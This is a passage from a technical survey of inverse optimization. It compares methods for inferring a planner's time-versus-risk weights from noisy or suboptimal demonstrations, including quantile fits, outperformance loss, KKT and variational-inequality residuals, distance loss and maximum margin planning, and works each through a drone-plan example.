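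Setting its slope to zero gives w = (1 − 2p)v + p. For v = 0.8, the fitted weight approaches 0.74 as the data grow if p = 0.1, and 0.65 if p = 0.25. Slips pull the estimate towards equal weights, and adding demonstrations doesn't remove this bias. Without slips, the fitted weight would approach 0.8, and the prediction error would shrink at the fast 1/T rate that Fatemi and colleagues proved for T demonstrations.

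Weights that vary from day to day distort the fit less in this family of instances. The expected loss is then the average of (w − that day's w)²/2, which is smallest at the mean of the daily values. The errors cancel because the thresholds are evenly spread. In the five-plan instance alone, a planner whose w is usually above 2/3 still produces a fit of exactly 2/3 as soon as one B appears.

### Ignoring the worst-fitting plans

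If a few slips cause most of the error in the fitted weights, one remedy is to leave them out. *Quantile Inverse Optimization* (Shahmoradi and Lee, 2019) adapts an idea from robust regression, which fits a line to most of the points and ignores the rest. The analyst chooses a share, such as 90%, and a threshold. The method accepts any weights under which at least that share of the demonstrations lie within the threshold of an optimal plan. The remaining demonstrations have no influence, however far they are from an optimal plan.

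They measure error as the distance from the demonstration to the nearest optimal plan, not as the difference in cost. With nine As and one D, requiring 90% of the demonstrations to be within a threshold of zero accepts every w from 2/3 to 1, the same range as without D. Requiring 100% at that threshold accepts no w. Measured on time and risk, D is about 1.4 units from B and 4.2 from A, so raising the threshold to 1.5 while still requiring 100% accepts only w = 2/3, where A and B are both optimal.

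Shahmoradi and Lee developed the method because ordinary fits to linear programs can be very unstable. In one of their examples, the feasible set is a square and the data are four points near one corner. Shifting two of the points by 0.1 in each direction rotates the fitted cost vector by 90 degrees, moving all the weight to a different decision. Adding one outlier to the original points has the same effect.

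The method must find a group of demonstrations and a set of weights that suit each other. It first tests the cost vectors perpendicular to each constraint, because if any cost vector is acceptable, at least one of these is. It then looks for the largest combination of constraints that suits the same group. A cost vector from the interior of a large combination is safer, because small changes to it are less likely to move the best plan far from the data. If the combination has as many constraints as there are decision variables, the best plan is unique and lies within the threshold of every demonstration in the group.

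This search is NP-hard. With 50 decision variables, 300 constraints and 500 demonstrations, a commercial solver found no feasible answer in 5,000 seconds. The paper's main algorithm took about 6 to 50 minutes, depending on the threshold. The paper's fastest approximation took 10 to 13 seconds but found much smaller combinations.

They also simulated a small shipping network in which noisy decisions arrived in 600 batches. With a share of 75%, the set of accepted costs stopped changing after batch 415 and contained the true costs. The set stopped changing sooner when the share was 100%, but it excluded the true costs. The ordinary distance-minimising fit never found the true costs either.

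This robustness makes the answer less definite. The method returns a set of possible weights, and in the five-plan example the data give no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.7 or 0.95. The analyst also has to guess what share of the plans are bad. If one mission in ten falls on a day when a closed corridor makes B the right choice, assuming that 90% of plans are good discards those Bs as mistakes. The method also needs a linear forward problem, so it can't handle most vehicle assignment problems.

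### Weights that beat the demonstrations

Another remedy, proposed by Kitaoka (2026) in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, is to look for weights whose best plan is at least as good as the demonstration on every feature. If a careless person's plan takes more time and risk than necessary, weights that reproduce the carelessness are of little use to an automated planner, which would do better to find the plan the person was aiming for.

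The outperformance loss replaces each demonstration with the best plan under w among those no worse than it on any feature, then takes that plan's suboptimality gap. Every plan qualifies as a replacement for E, so E's loss is zero at every w. With nine As and one E, the ordinary fit gives w = 2/3 with a loss of 0.5, while under the outperformance loss every w from 2/3 to 1 fits equally well.

The method does not help with nine As and one D. Only B and D are at least as good as D on both features, so the method treats D as B. When w is at least 2/3, the average loss is 0.6w − 0.4, and the fit again gives w = 2/3, now with a loss of zero. At that weight a solver may return A, which carries more risk than D, or B, which is slower than the nine As. No plan in the list is as good as both A and D on both features. Kitaoka acknowledges that when plans tie, a loss of zero does not guarantee that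 the solver will return one that beats the demonstration.

The method works for mixed-integer problems. At each step it calls the solver twice per instance, first to find the best plan overall and then to find the best plan whose features are all at least as good as the demonstration's. This second plan replaces the observed one in the subgradient formula, which is otherwise unchanged. But the loss is no longer convex, because the replacement can change with the weights, and the search may stop at a local minimum. A second algorithm alternates between fixing the replacements and refitting the weights. It finishes in a finite number of rounds if each refit is exact, but it can also end at a local minimum.

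Kitaoka compared the two losses on five problems, using three optimisation methods for each. The score was how far the fitted plans fell short of the demonstrations, summed over features. The outperformance loss did better more often than worse in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

The outperformance loss showed its clearest gains on a simulated knapsack problem, which involves choosing item quantities under a capacity limit. Kitaoka made the demonstrations by lowering each optimal quantity by 1 with probability 0.2. With 20 item types and plain subgradient steps, the outperformance loss found weights that matched or beat every demonstration in 98% of runs, compared with 16% for the suboptimality loss. With 100 item types, the figures were 76% and 0%. The outperformance loss did worse in only one comparison, also on the knapsack problem. With a method called the Online Newton Step, the suboptimality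 loss did better in 148 of 250 runs. Kitaoka suggests this method had not converged within the allowed number of solver calls.

The knapsack test suits the method especially well, because every error makes a plan worse without trading one feature for another. The real-data tests are less tailored to the method. In one, the demonstrations were the sets of papers that researchers had cited, with each set valued by how well it covered different words. The outperformance loss won 92 of 100 runs of this test with plain subgradient steps. In all five problems, however, the score used for comparison is the quantity that the outperformance loss was designed to improve, and Kitaoka computed it on the same demonstrations used for fitting.

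Suppose the fitted weights produce a unique best plan that matches or beats the demonstration in all N observed instances. The probability that they fail on a new instance is then guaranteed to be at most roughly proportional to d/N, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weights. For yes-or-no decisions, the bound also includes a term of order d²/N.

The method is designed to beat the demonstrations, not to explain them. If D saves fuel, which the model leaves out, replacing D with B overrides a sensible choice. The method fails on the earlier plan with time 7 and risk 3, because no listed plan is at least as good on both features and no w makes the plan itself optimal. The loss can also be too easy to satisfy. Kitaoka proves that for a family of discrete problems with M♮-convex feasible sets, equal weights bring the loss to zero whatever the demonstrations were. In such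 a problem, w = 1/2 would perfectly fit both a planner who cared almost entirely about time and one who cared almost entirely about risk.

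## Measuring violated optimality conditions or distance between plans

Instead of comparing costs, one can measure how badly a demonstration violates the conditions that every optimal plan satisfies, or how far it is from the plan that is optimal under the candidate weights. Fits based on optimality conditions are easy to compute but can be badly wrong when the demonstrations are noisy. Fits based on distance are much less sensitive to noise, but they are hard to compute, and it is not always clear how to define the distance between two vehicle assignments.

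### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

Write the forward problem as minimising a cost f(x) subject to constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions attach a non-negative multiplier λᵢ to each constraint. In a linear program, these multipliers are the dual values from the previous section. A plan x satisfies the conditions if there are multipliers for which all of the following hold:

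- Feasibility: gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every constraint.
- Stationarity: ∇f(x) + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0, where ∇ denotes the slopes with respect to each decision. Any small change that would lower the cost runs into a constraint.
- Complementary slackness: λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 for every constraint. A constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero.

If the cost and constraints are convex and some plan satisfies every constraint with room to spare, the optimal plans are exactly those that satisfy these conditions.

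Suppose an operator chooses how many kilometres, x, a route should swing wide of a danger zone, from 0 to 5. Each kilometre adds one unit of time and removes one unit of risk, so it changes the total cost by w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. At w = 0.8 this is 0.6, so the best choice is x = 0. The lower limit on x then has a multiplier of 0.6, the upper limit has a multiplier of zero, and all the optimality conditions hold.

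Now suppose the operator submits x = 1. At w = 0.8, stationarity still requires a multiplier of 0.6 on the lower limit, but the plan is 1 km from that limit, so complementary slackness fails by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. This is the plan's KKT residual. At w = 0.5, the detour has no effect on the total cost, both multipliers can be zero, and the residual disappears. Here, making the weights sum to 1 does not stop a fit from choosing weights whose effects cancel out.

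### Two convex fits

In *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011) choose weights and multipliers that make the stationarity and complementary-slackness residuals small across all demonstrations, for example by minimising the sum of their squares. They leave out feasibility violations because these do not depend on the weights.

The three researchers fix the weight of one known part of the objective at 1 to rule out all-zero weights. In a simulated test, they fitted a quadratic utility function to 200 purchases of five products by a consumer whose true utility was a sum of square roots. The relative prediction error on new data was 6%. But the simulated consumer always bought the optimal quantities, so the test shows how the method handles a slightly wrong objective but doesn't cover noise.

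Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium Using Inverse Optimization*, start from a different condition, called a variational inequality. For a convex problem, a feasible plan y is optimal exactly when

∇f(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0 for every feasible plan x.

This condition means that moving from y towards any other feasible plan does not initially lower the cost. The method gives each demonstration a slack, the amount by which the left-hand side may fall below zero, and fits the weights to keep the slacks small. The condition also covers equilibria, in which several people each optimise their own objective. In traffic, for instance, each driver picks a route given the congestion the others cause. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate travel costs from traffic counts by assuming the flows are roughly in equilibrium.

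Both fits are convex when the cost is linear in the weights because, as in the duality-gap fit, the observed plan is a set of known numbers. When the constraints are linear, duality again removes the need to check the variational inequality separately for every feasible plan.

### Why whole-number decisions are different

Suppose a drone can lift 3 kg and each package weighs 2 kg. An operator who wants to deliver as many packages as possible sends one, leaving 1 kg of capacity unused. This plan is optimal, but complementary slackness sets the multiplier on the weight limit to zero, so a fit can satisfy stationarity with no residual only by giving deliveries no value. This happens because the KKT conditions treat the number of packages as continuous, which would make the optimum 1.5 packages, even though packages cannot be split.

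When plans x must be whole numbers and costs are linear, the variational inequality still works in principle. It holds exactly when no other plan costs less, and its slack is the suboptimality gap. However, no compact dual can then replace the long list of plans. With curved costs, an optimal plan can violate the inequality. Suppose a vehicle carries either 0 or 1 spare batteries at a cost of (x − 0.4)². Carrying none costs 0.16 and carrying one costs 0.36, so carrying none is better. But the slope at zero is −0.8, so x = 0 violates the inequality.

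### One unknown and noisy records

Aswani and colleagues tested both fits on the forward problem of choosing x between −1 and 1 to minimise (θ + u)x. The input u is known and varies evenly between −1 and 1 across instances. The unknown θ is truly 1, and the fits search for it between −1 and 1. The true coefficient θ + u is therefore never negative, so x = −1 is always a best choice. The recorded decisions include normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1, so about half of them fall below −1, outside the permitted range.

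Let c = θ + u, and let e be the noise in a record. When c is positive, stationarity requires a multiplier of c on the lower limit. The record is at a distance e from that limit, so the complementary-slackness residual has size c × e. The fit cannot change e, but it can shrink c by lowering θ. A smaller multiplier would reduce this residual but violate stationarity. The minimum sum of the two squared residuals is c²e²/(1 + e²), which still shrinks with c.

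Lowering θ too far has a cost, because c turns negative in instances where u is below −θ. There the model predicts x = +1, while the records cluster around −1. Averaged over u and the noise, the loss is

[a(1 + θ)³ + b(1 − θ)³]/6,

where a and b are the average squared residuals, per unit of c², when c is positive and negative respectively. For the KKT fit, a is about 0.34 and b about 0.72, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0.18. The variational-inequality fit has the same form of loss with a = 0.5 and b about 5.0, and its lowest point is at θ = 0.52.

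The table compares these calculated limits with the average errors that Aswani and colleagues found over 100 repetitions. It also includes the distance loss, which measures how far each record is from the predicted decision.

| Fit | Calculated long-run θ | Error, 10 records | Error, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKT residual | 0.18 | 0.8686 | 0.8170 |
| Variational inequality | 0.52 | 0.5552 | 0.4780 |
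| Distance loss | 1 | 0.2616 | 0.0009 |

A hundred times more data hardly helps the fits based on optimality conditions, because they are converging to the wrong answer.

The tiny error of the distance loss is partly due to the set-up. Any θ above 1 would also predict −1 every time, so the data alone can't rule out such values, but the search range excludes them. When Aswani and colleagues instead drew the true θ at random between −1 and 1, the distance estimates from 1,000 records still agreed with the true values.

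The ranking of the other two fits depends on the problem. In a second test, the forward problem was to minimise x² − (θ + u)x for x between 0 and 1, with a true θ of 0.5. With 1,000 records, the errors were 0.024 for the KKT fit, 0.30 for the variational inequality and 0.006 for the distance loss. The best decision in this problem often lies strictly between the limits, where all the multipliers are zero and the KKT fit works much like ordinary least squares. In a linear program, the best decision almost always lies on a limit.

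### The same gap with a different penalty

The way the fit penalises the suboptimality gap explains why these results seem to contradict the earlier finding that zero-mean noise is harmless to the signed gap. With a linear cost, the variational-inequality slack and the suboptimality gap are the same quantity. In their appendix, Aswani and colleagues write the variational-inequality fit as minimising the average squared slack, where each slack must be at least as large as the gap. When a record looks better than the best feasible plan, its gap is negative, so the smallest penalty is zero.

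In the one-variable problem, the gap is c × e when c is positive. Averaging the gaps with their signs lets positive and negative gaps cancel, and the average loss is (1 − θ)²/2, which is lowest at the true value, θ = 1. Squaring the gaps prevents them from cancelling and moves the minimum to θ = 0.38. Ignoring negative gaps moves it to 0.67 without squaring and 0.52 with squaring. The KKT fit also squares its residuals, so its errors cannot cancel either.

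### Distance from the predicted plan

For each demonstration y, the distance loss is the smallest value of ‖y − x‖² over all plans x that are optimal under the candidate weights. It works like least squares in ordinary regression, except that an optimisation problem produces the prediction. If the noise has mean zero and is independent of the instance and the true plan, the expected loss splits into two parts:

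expected loss = average squared distance between the predicted and true plans + noise variance.

The candidate weights affect only the distance between the plans, which is zero at the true weights. The KKT fit can reduce the measured effect of noise by shrinking a coefficient, but this loss has no such coefficient.

Aswani and colleagues prove that the estimator is statistically consistent under several conditions. The forward problem must be convex, with a bounded feasible set that has a nonempty interior. The possible weights must form a closed and bounded set, and the noise must have finite variance as well as the properties above. Any wrong weights must lead to a different plan than the true weights do in a positive share of instances. For any fixed weights, the probability of drawing an instance with tied best plans must be zero.

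Repeating the five-plan instance violates the last two conditions. For the planner who submitted A nine times and D once, the predicted plan is A when w is above 2/3, and the average squared distance in time and risk is 1.8. At w = 2/3, A and B are both optimal, and the loss compares each record with the nearer one, which lowers the average to 0.2. This fit therefore selects w = 2/3, the same tie as the suboptimality loss.

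Varied instances remove this problem, and the distance loss can then do better than the suboptimality loss, even when human slips do not average to zero. In the earlier family of two-plan instances, a planner with a true weight of 0.8 chose the worse plan 10% of the time, and the suboptimality fit approached 0.74. The distance fit approaches 0.8, because in every instance the correct prediction is closer to the records on average. This holds for any slip rate below one half. If the weights vary from day to day, the distance fit approaches their median and the suboptimality fit their mean.

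The distance loss also predicts well when the model is slightly wrong. Aswani and colleagues generated data from one quadratic problem and fitted another with a different curvature. With 1,000 records, the prediction error above the unavoidable noise was 0.0017 for the distance loss, 0.0042 for the variational inequality and 0.0132 for the KKT fit. But with only 10 records, the KKT fit had the lowest error.

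They also used real data from one thermostat in a university building. In the model, occupants weighed energy savings against staying near a preferred temperature, which changed with the weather. The model was fitted to 1,000 settings and tested on 14,500 others. The mean squared error was 1.31 with the distance loss, 2.22 with the KKT fit, and 2.21 with the variational inequality, so typical errors were about 1.1°F instead of 1.5°F.

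### Searching for the best distance

In the five-plan instance, the predicted plan stays the same as w moves within a range and then jumps at a tie. The distance loss is therefore flat between jumps, so an algorithm can't use its slope to decide how to change w. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimising this loss is NP-hard in general, even when the forward problem is convex. Their proof uses a forward problem whose solution is a product of three unknown parameters, which is more complicated than a weighted sum. They note that the fit for linear programs belongs to a class of two-level problems that is also NP-hard in general.

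Their first algorithm is a grid search over evenly spaced parameter values. For each value, it finds the optimal plan nearest to each record, and it keeps the values with the lowest average distance. If the forward objective is not strictly convex, it accepts plans whose cost is within a small tolerance of the best, which smooths out the jumps.

A grid is practical for up to four or five parameters. For a single w, a spacing of 0.01 requires 101 grid points. The seven weights in the rescue-drone model of Shakeel and colleagues would require about 1.7 billion, and every instance must be solved at each point.

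Their semiparametric method smooths the plans before fitting any weights:

1. Replace each recorded plan with a weighted average of the plans from instances with similar inputs. Much of the noise cancels.
2. Find the weights that minimise the average duality gap of the smoothed plans. This is a convex problem.

The method still converges to the true weights if the forward objective is strictly convex (which excludes linear programs) and some further conditions hold. In a simulation with 100 unknown parameters and 1,000 records, its estimation error was 2.7, compared with 8.2 for the variational inequality and 17.8 for the KKT fit.

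Smoothing needs many instances that differ in only a few numerical inputs. The guaranteed bound on the smoothing error shrinks like n^(−1/(18m)), where n is the number of records and m is the number of inputs. Even with one input, halving this bound takes about 262,000 (2¹⁸) times as much data, although the method may do much better in practice.

Vehicle assignments are poorly suited to this approach because averaging a plan that sends drone 1 north with one that sends it south puts half a drone in each place. In the five-plan example, the average of A and C has time 5 and risk 5, the same as D, which is never optimal.

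### Many records of one decision

Sometimes every record is a noisy observation of the same decision, as when a log stores one standing plan many times. The usual distance fit gives each record its own optimal plan, so the optimization problem grows with the number of records. Ahmadi and colleagues' pooled method finds a single optimal plan for all the records and reports every set of weights under which that plan is optimal. With squared distance, it needs only the average of the records.

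Nine As and one D average to time 2.3 and risk 7.7. If mixtures of plans count as feasible, the nearest optimal point is on the line between A and B, at time 2.18 and risk 7.64. Only w = 2/3 makes that point optimal. To avoid such answers, Ahmadi and colleagues add a step that rounds the point to a corner of the feasible set if a test on the loss allows it. Rounding to A would restore the whole range of w from 2/3 to 1. They prove that, in linear problems with a unique best plan and noise that averages out, this procedure finds the right corner with probability tending to one.

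Pooling is also much faster. With 50 variables and 10,000 records, the median run took 8 milliseconds using squared distance and 8 seconds using absolute distance. The standard mixed-integer formulation, which gives each record its own optimal plan, reached its time limit at 100 records.

### Estimating how much suboptimality a planner accepts

The distance loss treats every deviation from the optimal plan as noise in the record. Aswani (2017), in *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions Applications to Inverse Approximate Optimization*, allows for both bounded noise in the record and a planner who accepts any plan within a tolerance ε of the best cost. The aim is to estimate both ε and the weights.

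For each candidate pair of weights and tolerance ε, the estimator measures how far each record lies outside the set of plans that the tolerance and the noise together could explain. It minimises the average squared distance plus a small penalty of ε/n, where n is the number of records. Without this penalty, a large enough tolerance would explain any data with any weights.

Aswani proves that the estimates approach the true tolerance and weights if the analyst knows the range of the noise, the planner's choices spread over the whole set of acceptable plans, and different parameters lead to different data. The KKT and variational-inequality fits cannot separate noise from suboptimality. In one example where the true tolerance is 1, their estimates of the tolerance grow without limit as the noise grows.

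For example, the spread of choices matters when a planner chooses A in nine missions and D in one. If the records contain no noise, the estimator sets ε = 1 and accepts any w from 1/2 to 2/3, because these weights put both A and D within 1 unit of the best cost. Explaining D with the true w of 0.8 would require a tolerance of 1.8. One slip therefore changes the estimated tolerance for all ten missions, and the nine choices of A count no more than a single A would. A planner who chose at random among acceptable plans would be unlikely to produce such data, but a careful planner who occasionally slips easily could.

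### When several decision-makers react to one another

If several operators share an airspace, the best plan for each may depend on what the others do. The variational inequality can handle such equilibria, but *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) found that it is fragile. The paper instead extends the suboptimality gap to games by adding up how much each player could gain by changing only their own action.

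In a simulation of 50 markets, 20 firms chose how much to sell in up to seven places. Noise was added to the equilibrium quantities, and any infeasible result was moved back into the feasible range. Without noise, the variational-inequality fit and the suboptimality fit both predicted new equilibria almost perfectly. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the equilibrium's size, the error of the variational-inequality fit rose sharply, while that of the suboptimality fit grew slowly. With noisy data, adding samples worsened the variational-inequality fit and improved the suboptimality fit.

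The cause resembles that of the shrinking coefficient in the one-variable problem. The variational-inequality fit uses only the slopes of the objectives at the noisy actions, so it can reduce its loss by flattening those slopes. The suboptimality fit solves for each player's best response, so it also uses the objective's curvature away from the observed action. If each player's utility is linear in their own action, there is no curvature, and Feik and colleagues prove that the two losses are identical.

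They also prove that the suboptimality loss is at least a constant times the squared distance to the predicted equilibrium. If the constant is positive, a small loss guarantees a small distance. But for a single planner with a linear cost, the slopes are the same everywhere and the constant is zero, so two plans can be far apart and have almost the same cost.

### Is distance the right measure for human plans?

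Suppose two drones have to search a northern and a southern region, and four yes-or-no variables record which drone goes where. Swapping the drones changes all four variables, for a squared distance of 4. If the drones are interchangeable, both plans are optimal and the loss uses whichever is nearer to the recorded plan. But if one drone starts a hundred metres closer to the northern region, only one plan is optimal, and the swap counts as a large error even though it makes the plan only slightly worse. Moving a single task to another drone changes only two variables, for a squared distance of 2, but it might send that drone across the whole valley.

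Measuring distance on features avoids the problem with swaps but creates others. The squared distance from A is 20 to B and 18 to D, so D looks like the smaller mistake, although B is better on both features. Halving the unit of time reverses the order, because the distance becomes 32 to B and 45 to D. The suboptimality gap is always smaller for B than for D.

Li and colleagues show that the average distance between predicted and true decisions limits how much value the predicted decisions lose under the true weights, so a small distance guarantees a small loss of value. However, a fit can have a large distance loss and still propose plans that the operator would find almost as good as the true ones.

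The choice of measure therefore depends on where the errors arise. Distance matches how the errors arose when operators choose carefully but the log distorts fuel loads or arrival times. If operators compare plans only roughly and often settle for one that is nearly as good as the best, distance can heavily penalise harmless differences, and the suboptimality gap is closer to what they were trying to minimise. Neither measure corrects for a rule missing from the model, such as the hidden cap on risk in the earlier example.

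## Requiring the chosen plan to win by a margin

For the planner who submitted A nine times and D once, minimizing either the suboptimality loss or the distance loss gives w = 2/3, where A ties with B. A margin is meant to prevent such ties. It requires the demonstrated plan's objective value to be lower than each rival's by at least a set amount.

A margin also removes the need to fix the sum of the weights, at least when the data contain no errors. Let the weight on time be a and the weight on risk be b, so that w = a/(a + b). If a planner submits A and the margin is 1, A must beat B by at least 1, so 2a − 4b ≥ 1. All-zero weights fail this condition because they make every plan equally good. When both weights are non-negative, any weights that meet this condition also meet the ones for C, D and E.

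The margin alone does not determine w. Weights of 8 and 2 satisfy the condition, and so do 3.5 and 1.5. Every w above 2/3 satisfies it if the weights are large enough. Margin methods therefore usually add a preference for small weights. The smallest weights that satisfy the condition are a = 0.5 and b = 0, which give w = 1.

### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, applied this idea to route planning for outdoor robots. The method learns a cost for each kind of terrain from example routes. In terms of costs, it requires the following for each demonstration and every feasible rival:

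cost of rival − cost of demonstration ≥ margin for that rival − slack.

The margin grows with the difference between the demonstration and the rival plan, so the demonstration has to win by more against a completely different plan than against a near-copy. For routes, the margin can be the number of map cells that the rival visits and the demonstration does not. For vehicle assignments, it can be the Hamming distance, which is the number of tasks that the two plans give to different vehicles.

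Slack is a non-negative allowance for demonstrations that miss the required margin. Without it, a single D would make the conditions impossible to meet. The fit chooses weights and slacks that minimise

½ × (sum of squared weights) + γ × (average slack).

The first term, the regulariser, keeps the weights small. The analyst sets γ, which determines how heavily slack is penalised relative to large weights. Ratliff and colleagues also allow squared slack and a scaling factor for demonstrations of different lengths.

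For given weights, the smallest permitted slack is the largest value, over all feasible plans, of

margin for the plan + cost of demonstration − cost of the plan.

The demonstration counts as one of the plans, with a margin of zero, so this value is never negative. It is the structured hinge loss, which is zero when the demonstration beats every other plan by its full margin and otherwise rises in proportion to the largest shortfall. Replacing the slack with this loss makes the objective a convex function of the weights alone.

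To compute the loss, a solver subtracts each rival plan's margin from its cost and finds the plan with the lowest result. If the margin is a sum over map cells or tasks, the subtraction only changes the cost of each cell or task, so the usual solver still works. The demonstration's features minus those of the plan the solver finds give a subgradient of the loss, and the regulariser adds a multiple of the weights.

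This example uses the nine As and one D, a margin of 1, no regulariser, and current weights of 0.4 on time and 0 on risk. For each A, the solver returns B, because B's discounted cost is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, compared with 0.8 for A. For D, it returns A. The average difference in features, chosen plan minus returned plan, is −1.5 for time and +3.3 for risk. A step of size 0.1 in the opposite direction gives weights of 0.55 and −0.33, and the algorithm replaces the negative weight with zero. Ratliff and colleagues prove that, with a regulariser and a constant step size, the weights quickly approach a region around the best fit but may keep moving within it. If the steps shrink over time, the weights reach the best fit itself, but more slowly.

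In one test, the learner saw a single route on a satellite image and then planned routes in a different area. It planned along roads after seeing a route that followed a road, and kept to the trees after seeing a route hidden among trees. A second test, with laser data from a helicopter, compared the method with a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move. The classifier was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its complete routes were poor. Hand-labelled costs also led to worse routes than the learned costs.

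The method aims to reproduce behaviour and does not assume that the teacher has true weights.

### The middle of the admissible range

*Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) proposes choosing the weights that are farthest from any tie between a demonstrated plan and an alternative. The weights that make every demonstration optimal form a cone, because only their ratios matter, and ties occur on its boundary. The proposed choice is the cone's incenter, the direction inside it that makes the largest possible angle with the nearest boundary.

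For one demonstration of A, suppose the boundaries are the tie with B and the requirement that weights be non-negative. In a plot of a against b, the cone runs from the direction (1, 0), where w = 1, to (2, 1), where w = 2/3. These directions are 26.6° apart, so the incenter is 13.3° from each, where b/a = tan 13.3° ≈ 0.236 and w ≈ 0.81. For one demonstration of B, the incenter is w = 0.5.

If y is the demonstration and φ gives a plan's features, the incenter solves

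maximise r subject to θ·(φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ r‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ for every rival x, with ‖θ‖ = 1.

Here θ is the list of weights and r is the sine of the angle to the nearest boundary. If the cone has an interior, one can instead set r to 1 and find the shortest θ that satisfies the inequalities. This version is a convex maximum margin problem without slack, in which the margin is the distance between the plans' features.

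The value of 0.81 depends on the fit keeping the weight on risk away from zero, just as it keeps away from the tie with B. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues' experiments without noise only require the weights to be at least zero. Applied to a single A, that rule gives weights of √5 and 0, or w = 1, because nothing keeps the weight on risk away from zero.

The circumcenter, an earlier proposal, minimises the largest angle between the chosen weights and any others in the cone. It protects against the worst case for the true weights, whereas the incenter protects against small changes in the data. With two weights, both are the middle of the cone, but with more weights they can differ. The circumcenter is hard to compute, since even checking the largest angle for one candidate is NP-hard. Fatemi and colleagues used the incenter to avoid ties in their error-free guarantee.

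Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compared seven methods on simulated problems with six yes-or-no decisions, up to 100 error-free demonstrations and ten random sets of true weights. The incenter and two more elaborate variants came closest to the true weights and decisions. The incenter took 98 seconds to run, the variants took 915 and 1,345, and the circumcenter took 1,323. Picking any admissible weights took 69 seconds but gave worse results.

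### The augmented suboptimality loss

When no weights fit every demonstration, the cone contains only the all-zero weights. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues therefore add slack, which leads to the augmented suboptimality loss:

loss = largest value over feasible x of [θ·(φ(y) − φ(x)) + d(y, x)].

The distance d(y, x) is the margin. With Hamming distance, a Euclidean regulariser and features that are linear in the decisions, the fit is the same as maximum margin planning. If d is zero everywhere, the loss is the plain suboptimality gap, and the fit again needs another rule to exclude all-zero weights.

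When a demonstration is feasible, the loss is at least the value of d between the demonstration and the predicted plan. If d is squared distance, this loss is therefore a convex upper bound on the distance loss. The bound can be loose, so the weights that minimise it may not minimise the distance.

The training algorithm, stochastic approximate mirror descent, repeats three steps:

1. Pick one demonstration at random.
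2. Solve its discounted forward problem, stopping early if necessary.
3. Update the weights using the difference in features. One version multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it.

With suitable step sizes, the expected excess loss after T rounds is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus the average error of the early-stopped solutions. In tests with 20 yes-or-no decisions, the solver had 0.03 seconds per problem. Random sampling, early stopping and multiplicative updates each sped up convergence, and using all three was fastest.

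To test the method on noisy data, the researchers simulated ten yes-or-no decisions with true costs between −1 and 1. They added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the costs separately for each demonstration. The augmented loss predicted decisions better than the plain suboptimality loss and the distance loss. Its runs took 241 seconds, compared with 230 for the suboptimality loss and 6,192 for the distance loss. However, the simulated planner always found the best plan for the perturbed costs, so the test covers small changes in weights but not slips or hidden rules.

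They also tested the model on one real data set, the records of 198 breast cancer patients. The model treated whether and when the disease returned as an expert's decision. On held-out patients, it misclassified recurrence 21% of the time, compared with 21.25% for a standard classifier. Because 47 of the 198 cases were recurrences, always predicting no recurrence would be wrong about 24% of the time. The records describe what happened to patients, so the test gives little evidence about whether the model can recover anyone's priorities.

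### Nine As and one D with a margin

With a margin of 1 for every rival, non-negative weights and no regulariser, the weights that best fit nine As and one D are (0.5, 0), or w = 1. The plain suboptimality fit was at the opposite edge, w = 2/3.

The difference comes from the size of the weights. For a given w above 2/3, A beats B by 1 only if the weights add up to at least 1/(6w − 4). With that total, each A has no loss and D has a loss of 2 + 1/(6w − 4). The average loss is

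0.2 + 0.1/(6w − 4),

which is 0.325 at the true w of 0.8 and 0.25 at w = 1. If the weights had to sum to 1, raising w would make D look worse. But raising w also widens A's lead over B, so smaller weights are enough to reach the margin, and smaller weights reduce the penalty for D. The second effect is stronger.

Fixing the sum of the weights at 1 removes this effect. If the chosen plan must beat every rival by a margin of m, the fit is then w = (4 + m)/6 for any m from 0 to 2. A margin of 0 gives 2/3, a margin of 1 gives 0.83, and a margin of 2 gives 1. A margin of 0.8 would recover the true weight, but the ten plans give no reason to choose that number.

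Changing the margin over a single rival can also change the fit. Ratliff and colleagues suggest requiring larger margins over choices the analyst knows are bad. Suppose the weights can again have any total and the margin over E rises from 1 to 10, while the others stay at 1. The fit moves from w = 1 to w = 0.76, although nobody submitted E and E is never the best plan. A's lead over E is 7a + b, so some weight on risk helps reach the larger margin while reducing the penalty for D relative to A. Even larger margins over E move the fit towards 2/3. Using the distance between features as the margin still gives w = 1.

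The fit also depends on the kind of slip. Replacing D with C or E leaves the unit-margin fit at w = 1, but replacing it with B makes every w above 2/3 fit equally well. The loss from B depends only on A's lead over B, which is 1 for all of these values of w.

If more than 40% of the submissions are D, all-zero weights have the lowest loss. They give every demonstration a loss of 1, while weights large enough to favour A add too much loss on the D submissions. A margin therefore does not always rule out all-zero weights when the fit allows slack, and fixing the sum of the weights can still help.

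### Reading the slack

At the fitted weights (0.5, 0), each A has no slack and D has a slack of 2.5, which is the margin of 1 plus D's suboptimality gap of 1.5. In general, with a unit margin, a demonstration with slack above 1 is not optimal under the fitted weights. One with slack between 0 and 1 is optimal but does not win by the full margin. These thresholds do not apply if the margin varies between rivals, because an optimal plan may then have a large slack.

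An analyst can use slack to decide which missions to examine, but not to determine why a plan fell short. B would have a slack of 2 at the same weights, whatever led the operator to submit it.

Slack can be zero even when the model is wrong. The earlier planner, for example, submitted B ten times because of a hidden cap on risk. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 make B beat every rival by at least 1, so all ten plans have zero slack, but the fitted w is 0.5 instead of 0.8.

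### When no plan has a majority

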